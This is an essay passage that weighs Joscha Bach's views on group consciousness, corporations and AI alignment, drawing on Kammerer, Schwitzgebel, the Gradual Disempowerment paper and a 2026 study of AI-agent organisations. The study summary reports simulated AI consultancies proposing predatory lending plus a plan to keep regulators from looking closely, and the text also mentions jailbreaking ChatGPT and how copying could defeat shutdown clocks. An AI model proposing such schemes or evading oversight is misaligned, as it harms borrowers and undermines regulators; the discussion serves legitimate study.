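Bach's criterion requires more than self-monitoring of the kind a census provides, because a census doesn't track what the country is paying attention to. Someone could accept Schwitzgebel's whole description of the United States and still deny, on Bach's grounds, that it is conscious. Schwitzgebel would reply that a particular design shouldn't matter so much. He describes planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to pass from one part to another, and sees no good reason why their slowness should rule out consciousness. Bach can hardly disagree about slowness, since he told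 The Jim Rutt Show that a tree might think, in some sense, at its own much slower pace.

He has a better argument in a suggestion he made to Rutt in 2026, that consciousness may be a consensus algorithm. The regions of a brain have to settle on one picture of what is happening, much as the computers that run a cryptocurrency have to agree on who holds each coin. A country whose citizens can't agree on who won the last election would do badly by that standard. (This kind of consensus needn't make a mind stupid, as Bach thinks it does to groups, because the brain can revise its picture a moment later.)

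François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, replies to Schwitzgebel with an exception. If a group behaves as though it had a conscious state only because some of its members consciously think about the group, then the group doesn't have that state. The exception doesn't cover the antheads, because their insects know nothing about the mammoth and simple neurons could do the same work, but it covers the United States, because its complex behaviour depends on people who think about the country and what it should do.

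Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers Kammerer with the case of Leo, who manages the video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of an ocean trench. On Tuesday Leo learns that the group exists, and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed, and keeps working only because he feels an obligation to the group. On Thursday he feels better. On one reading of Kammerer's rule, the group stops seeing that part of the trench on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, although neither the feeds nor the group's behaviour has changed. Kammerer could insist on a stricter sense of "depends", but Schwitzgebel thinks a very strict one would make the rule exclude almost nothing.

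If some version of the rule survives, it will be a strong reason to doubt that gods and nations of the kind Bach describes are conscious. Faith, in his sense, requires people to have the larger agent in mind and commit themselves to it, which no neuron does for a brain. A town founded on the seven policies could then be an agent without having any experiences. The rule would still allow a group to be conscious if its members didn't know they were part of it.

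## What does the view imply for aligning AI?

An organisation can have goals whether or not it can feel anything, and Bach expects it to pass them on to the machines it uses. This matters for alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want or value. In his 2015 essay for Edge, Bach argues that intelligence doesn't bring motives with it, and that people want power and self-preservation because primates evolved to want them. An artificial mind has no such history, so he expects its motives at first to be those of the companies, governments and other groups that put it to work. AI could make a company with a harmful business model "truly dangerous", and the same AI could help a charity do more good.

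Bach writes that generally intelligent machines will be fairly cheap once they are possible, and that large organisations will have to use them or risk extinction. He also writes, "Every society will get the AI it deserves." He didn't think the society of 2015 deserved a good one, because it produced things unsustainably, wasted resources and had institutions that couldn't fix either problem. So he ties building benevolent AI to building a society that gives its parts the right motives.

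A bank that pays its staff for every loan they sell shows why this is plausible. The staff may sell loans to people who can't repay them, and an AI system given the same target may do the same thing faster. Teaching the system to be more polite won't help much. But the essay leaves out the AI developer, which trains the system before the bank gets it and may have trained it to refuse to sell such loans.

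### Animals and tumours

By 2023 Bach spoke more favorably of companies. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that, growing up under socialism in East Germany, he learned that corporations were totally evil. Some seemed to be, but many others turned out to be surprisingly benevolent, and he doesn't think this is only because people keep fighting them. He compares corporations to animals in a large ecosystem and says they are still mostly under the control of people who want the ecosystem to flourish. For example, he thinks Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, sincerely wanted to secure the free world's supply of chips, even if other companies make many of them. This example is weak evidence that corporations are benevolent, because Bach used to work for Intel and because, in his own view, a corporation's goals differ from those of its staff.

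He still calls corporations dangerous and wants protection against their overreach. He worries most about regulatory capture, in which companies get the rules written in their favour. For example, OpenAI might persuade the US government to require an approval process costing millions of dollars, like the one for new medicines, before anybody trains a language model. A small group of kids could then never build one. Bach thinks OpenAI and Google are good things as long as other kinds of organisation can still start up beside them.

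In the same conversation, he distinguishes agents by the length of the game they play. A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it grows in, because it usually kills the body and dies with it. He says we should ideally build AI agents that play the longest possible game, which is to hold off entropy for as long as possible while doing interesting things. Entropy is roughly disorder, which builds up unless something uses energy to limit it. He worries that AI built from language models may not take responsibility for what it is, because it doesn't understand the longer games.

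The contrast works well for a fishing company that empties its own waters, but a long game isn't always a good one, as Bach's own remarks to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 suggest. He said it helps that rulers die. The Mongols gave their khans absolute power, but when a khan died they stopped what they were doing and reconsidered. Institutions don't die, and he thinks they drift away from their purpose as a result. An agency that has protected its own budget for two centuries has played a very long game at everybody else's expense. Bach could answer that the larger system's game is the one that counts. In that case, however, the trouble with a cancer is that it harms the body, not that it dies early. Bach mentions the infectious cancers of Tasmanian devils, which outlive every host by spreading from animal to animal, but outliving their hosts doesn't make these cancers any better.

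### Why Bach proposes love

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Bach explained why he doubts the usual approaches to alignment. AI ethics, as he describes it, tries to make a system's output match human values. But people disagree about values, and developers tend to enforce theirs with hidden instructions and filters instead of getting the system to understand why those values are good. The night after ChatGPT came out, he and some friends got around its restrictions in about an hour. He expects the interests of existing industries to shape regulation. People who fear that AI will wipe out humanity mostly try to delay research or keep it secret, and he doesn't expect that to work for long either. In his view, nobody can regulate or align a system that is too smart, although people may be able to influence how it starts out.

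A smarter system could find gaps in its rules that its makers missed. Whether it would look for them depends on its goals, which Bach himself says intelligence doesn't determine. So his argument is strong against filters and restrictions, but much weaker against attempts to give a system good goals.

Bach's own proposal relies on love, by which he means shared service to a next-level agent. He says love aligns parents with children, friends with each other, and even strangers who share a cause. Without it, only coercion and trade are left, and a powerful AI may have no use for either. It might have no reason to leave us our fields when it could cover them with solar cells.

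Rutt suggested fairness as an alternative. In a well-known experiment, a monkey working for cucumber refuses to continue once it sees another monkey getting grapes. Bach replied that fairness depends on a balance of power. Monkeys can retaliate against each other, but a rabbit can't retaliate against a mountain lion, and the lion may see nothing unfair in eating it. This is a good reply, and it explains why he wants a bond that doesn't depend on what the weaker side can offer or threaten. But an AI could find a shared purpose with other AIs more easily than with us, and his policies for forming a larger agent don't specify who should belong to it.

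They don't guarantee a good purpose either, as Rutt pointed out in his objection about the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Bach replied that the underlying purpose of life on Earth is to deal with entropy by maintaining its complexity and agency. He hopes a planetary mind will take in existing organisms, but fears it might erase them and start over.

This fails as an answer to Rutt, because a murderous state can be very good at maintaining itself. The purpose doesn't even protect humanity. Bach said in the same reply that climate change may kill off many species, perhaps including ours, and that life will carry on. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he had also asked whether AIs might do better to sterilise the planet and cover it with solar cells, and said he didn't know.

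Bach gave Fridman a better answer a few months later. He said that he cares about other conscious agents, and that an AI may need to value consciousness to treat him as worth cooperating with. He therefore wants to make building conscious AI a primary goal. That would at least give the AI a reason to care about people. But the people who ran Nazi Germany were conscious too, so consciousness wouldn't guarantee that the AI acted on that reason.

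### Can rules restrain companies but not AI?

Bach wants rules that restrain corporations, yet he doubts that rules can restrain AI. These positions are consistent if the gap in ability is what matters. The people who judge, regulate and compete with a company are about as clever as the people who run it, while a far smarter AI would have no equals to restrain it.

But the gap has to be very wide. Intel knows more about chips than the officials who regulate it, but it still has to pay its taxes and obey export rules, because a customs officer can stop a shipment without understanding chips. Bach's argument requires AI that outdoes people at almost everything, including law and persuasion. Alexander and Yudkowsky deny that companies are anything like that, so we can't learn much about whether Bach is right from the history of regulating companies. His complaint about licensing language models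 is separate, since rules that favour big firms would be unfair even if the models were stupid. And people still run the companies that build AI, so rules can constrain those companies even if the AI they might eventually build is beyond anyone's control.

Bach told the Future of Life Institute that governments mostly fail because people at every level follow their true incentives, and that he doesn't know how to change this. But he recommends competition. With two drug agencies, for example, one might let patients import a medicine from Canada without another trial, and people could subscribe to the agency they preferred. A central body would only check that each medicine matched its label. He sees a similar benefit in having several AGIs, because people could turn one off without everything else breaking down, and could build in a clock that would eventually shut each one down.

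Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, replied that competition would also push the systems to enhance themselves. He said competition works between chipmakers because somebody above them sets the rules, but nobody stood above the United States and the Soviet Union. Bach said the Cold War had been great for central Europe, and Aguirre answered that it was great given that there was no nuclear war.

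Aguirre has the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because Bach himself had said that a mind that could expand without limit would have no obvious reason to want competitors. Competition therefore protects people only until one system can win outright.

Bach expects AI to be built despite the danger, and he thinks that humanity is in trouble without it. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* (2023), he compares AGI to nuclear weapons. As soon as it is possible, he argues, every major power will try to build it for fear that another will get it first and control the world. He also says we are "locusts who are in swarming mode", with no plan for making our way of life last, and that AI might help by letting people foresee the consequences of their choices and coordinate. His interviewer asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty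 years from causes other than AI. Bach said he couldn't put any numbers on it, but his case for going ahead depends on comparing this risk with the risk from AI.

He has since become more relaxed. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Joscha Bach: AGI, Consciousness, and the Evolution of Intelligence* (June 2026), he calls AI "a lot safer and more equitable than I thought it would be". He had expected companies to hoard the best models, but anybody can use something close to them for $20 a month. He now thinks a lot depends on whether AI is centralised, as in state surveillance, or decentralised, with systems that serve their users. But he describes today's models as idiot savants, so he can learn little from their good behaviour about the systems that worried him in 2023.

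### When AI takes over the roles

Bach came closest to describing an organisation staffed by machines when he discussed the FDA, the US drug regulator, in 2021. He expected that if the FDA became a fully automatic set of rules, especially one that optimised itself, it would align more and more with its own incentives. An automatic process has no official who might bend a rule, or at least complain about it, when required to refuse a dying patient.

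Sandberg stresses the continuity instead. Sandberg, in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, treats laws, queues and markets as tools that extend human thinking, and argues that software, especially AI, can extend it further. (He and Bach also took up AI, coordination and corruption in a recorded discussion, *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg — AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan*, from 2026.)

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might lose out even so. People influence states and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, this reason weakens. Losses of influence can also reinforce each other, because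 whoever gains economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. People might permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power.

Something similar happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue, where a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. This isn't inevitable. Norway had strong democratic institutions when it struck oil in 1969 and kept them, but it also still needed its citizens for nearly everything else.

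Only part of this argument is Bach's. He says that machines could fill the roles, that competition will force organisations to use AI, and that an automated agency would follow its own incentives. The idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and the conclusion about losing control, come from Kulveit and colleagues. Bach came close to the first idea when he asked why a powerful AI would leave us our fields, but he was asking about an AI's attitude to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that remains even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

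Bach's recent remarks about work amount to an objection. He told Info-Tech's podcast in 2026 that technology has always moved people from tedious jobs to better ones, and that as long as anything is worth doing, "there's always going to be jobs". He mentions raising children, education and art, and is confident that we will find ways to get food and services to the people who do them. But having something worthwhile to do is different from being needed. When tractors replaced farm workers' muscles, factories and offices needed their hands and minds. If AI can do the office work too, people's income may depend on somebody choosing to keep providing it. Bach is probably right that people won't run out of things to do, but this doesn't give them the bargaining power that workers have had.

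### A firm made of AI agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 tasks to test whether an organisation staffed entirely by AI agents behaves as well as its members would alone. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the experiments mainly used its Claude models. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem such as raising profits. Each of these was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had punished a company. The AI consultants worked as managers, specialists and interns and sent each other emails. In the other two tasks, a project manager and a team of coders wrote software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For comparison, a single agent running on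 the same model also did each task.

The researchers scored every result from 0 to 1 for business success and ethics. For the consultancy, another AI model graded the ethics against principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, they measured how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how far the organisations' average scores were above or below those of single agents.

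| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent recognised that the most profitable approach was predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organisation suggested finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and it included a plan to keep regulators from looking too closely.

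Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. People rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and they too scored the organisations' proposals lower on ethics, by 0.38 to 0.72. Shen and colleagues think dividing up the work largely caused the gap. An agent whose whole job was a financial projection didn't ask what the projection was for. Agents that raised concerns got little response, and the other agents stopped emailing them.

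This supports Bach's view that an organisation's conduct depends on more than the character of its members, and it fills the gap in his 2015 essay. The client's request was the same in both conditions. The values that the developer had trained into the model mostly guided its behaviour when one agent saw the whole problem, but had less influence when many agents each saw part of it. The effect varied by model and setting, however. With the newer Opus 4.5 it nearly vanished in two of the three settings, and the researchers found no consistent difference between the conditions for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics in both. They also compared AI organisations with single AI agents, not with human firms, which had supplied the bad examples.

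### Speed, copying and refusal

Companies and AI systems differ in ways that limit what we can learn about one from the other. Bach stresses the difference in speed. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a signal takes hundreds of milliseconds to cross the human cortex, while signals in a computer travel at closer to the speed of light. An AI that worked as a mind does might therefore relate to us as we relate to plants. Rutt hoped that such machines would be good gardeners, and Bach asked whether they wouldn't prune us. A company is slow even by human standards because it makes decisions through meetings and quarterly reports, so a court can spend three years on a case against it and still rule in time to affect what it does.

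AI models are also easier to copy than companies. A company that wants to double in size has to hire and train people, and a rival can't duplicate its staff and their habits. Anybody with an AI model's files and enough computers can run a thousand copies of it. This makes Bach's built-in clock less useful, since ending one copy leaves the others running. It also removes much of the benefit of majority voting, because 101 copies that all make the same mistake are no better than one.

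Finally, the people who make up a company can refuse to go along with it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The AI agents in the consultancy experiment could object as well, but their colleagues worked around them, and they had no newspaper or regulator to go to. A company that finds its AI workers too scrupulous may also be able to switch to another model within a day, whereas Google couldn't have replaced thousands of engineers that quickly.
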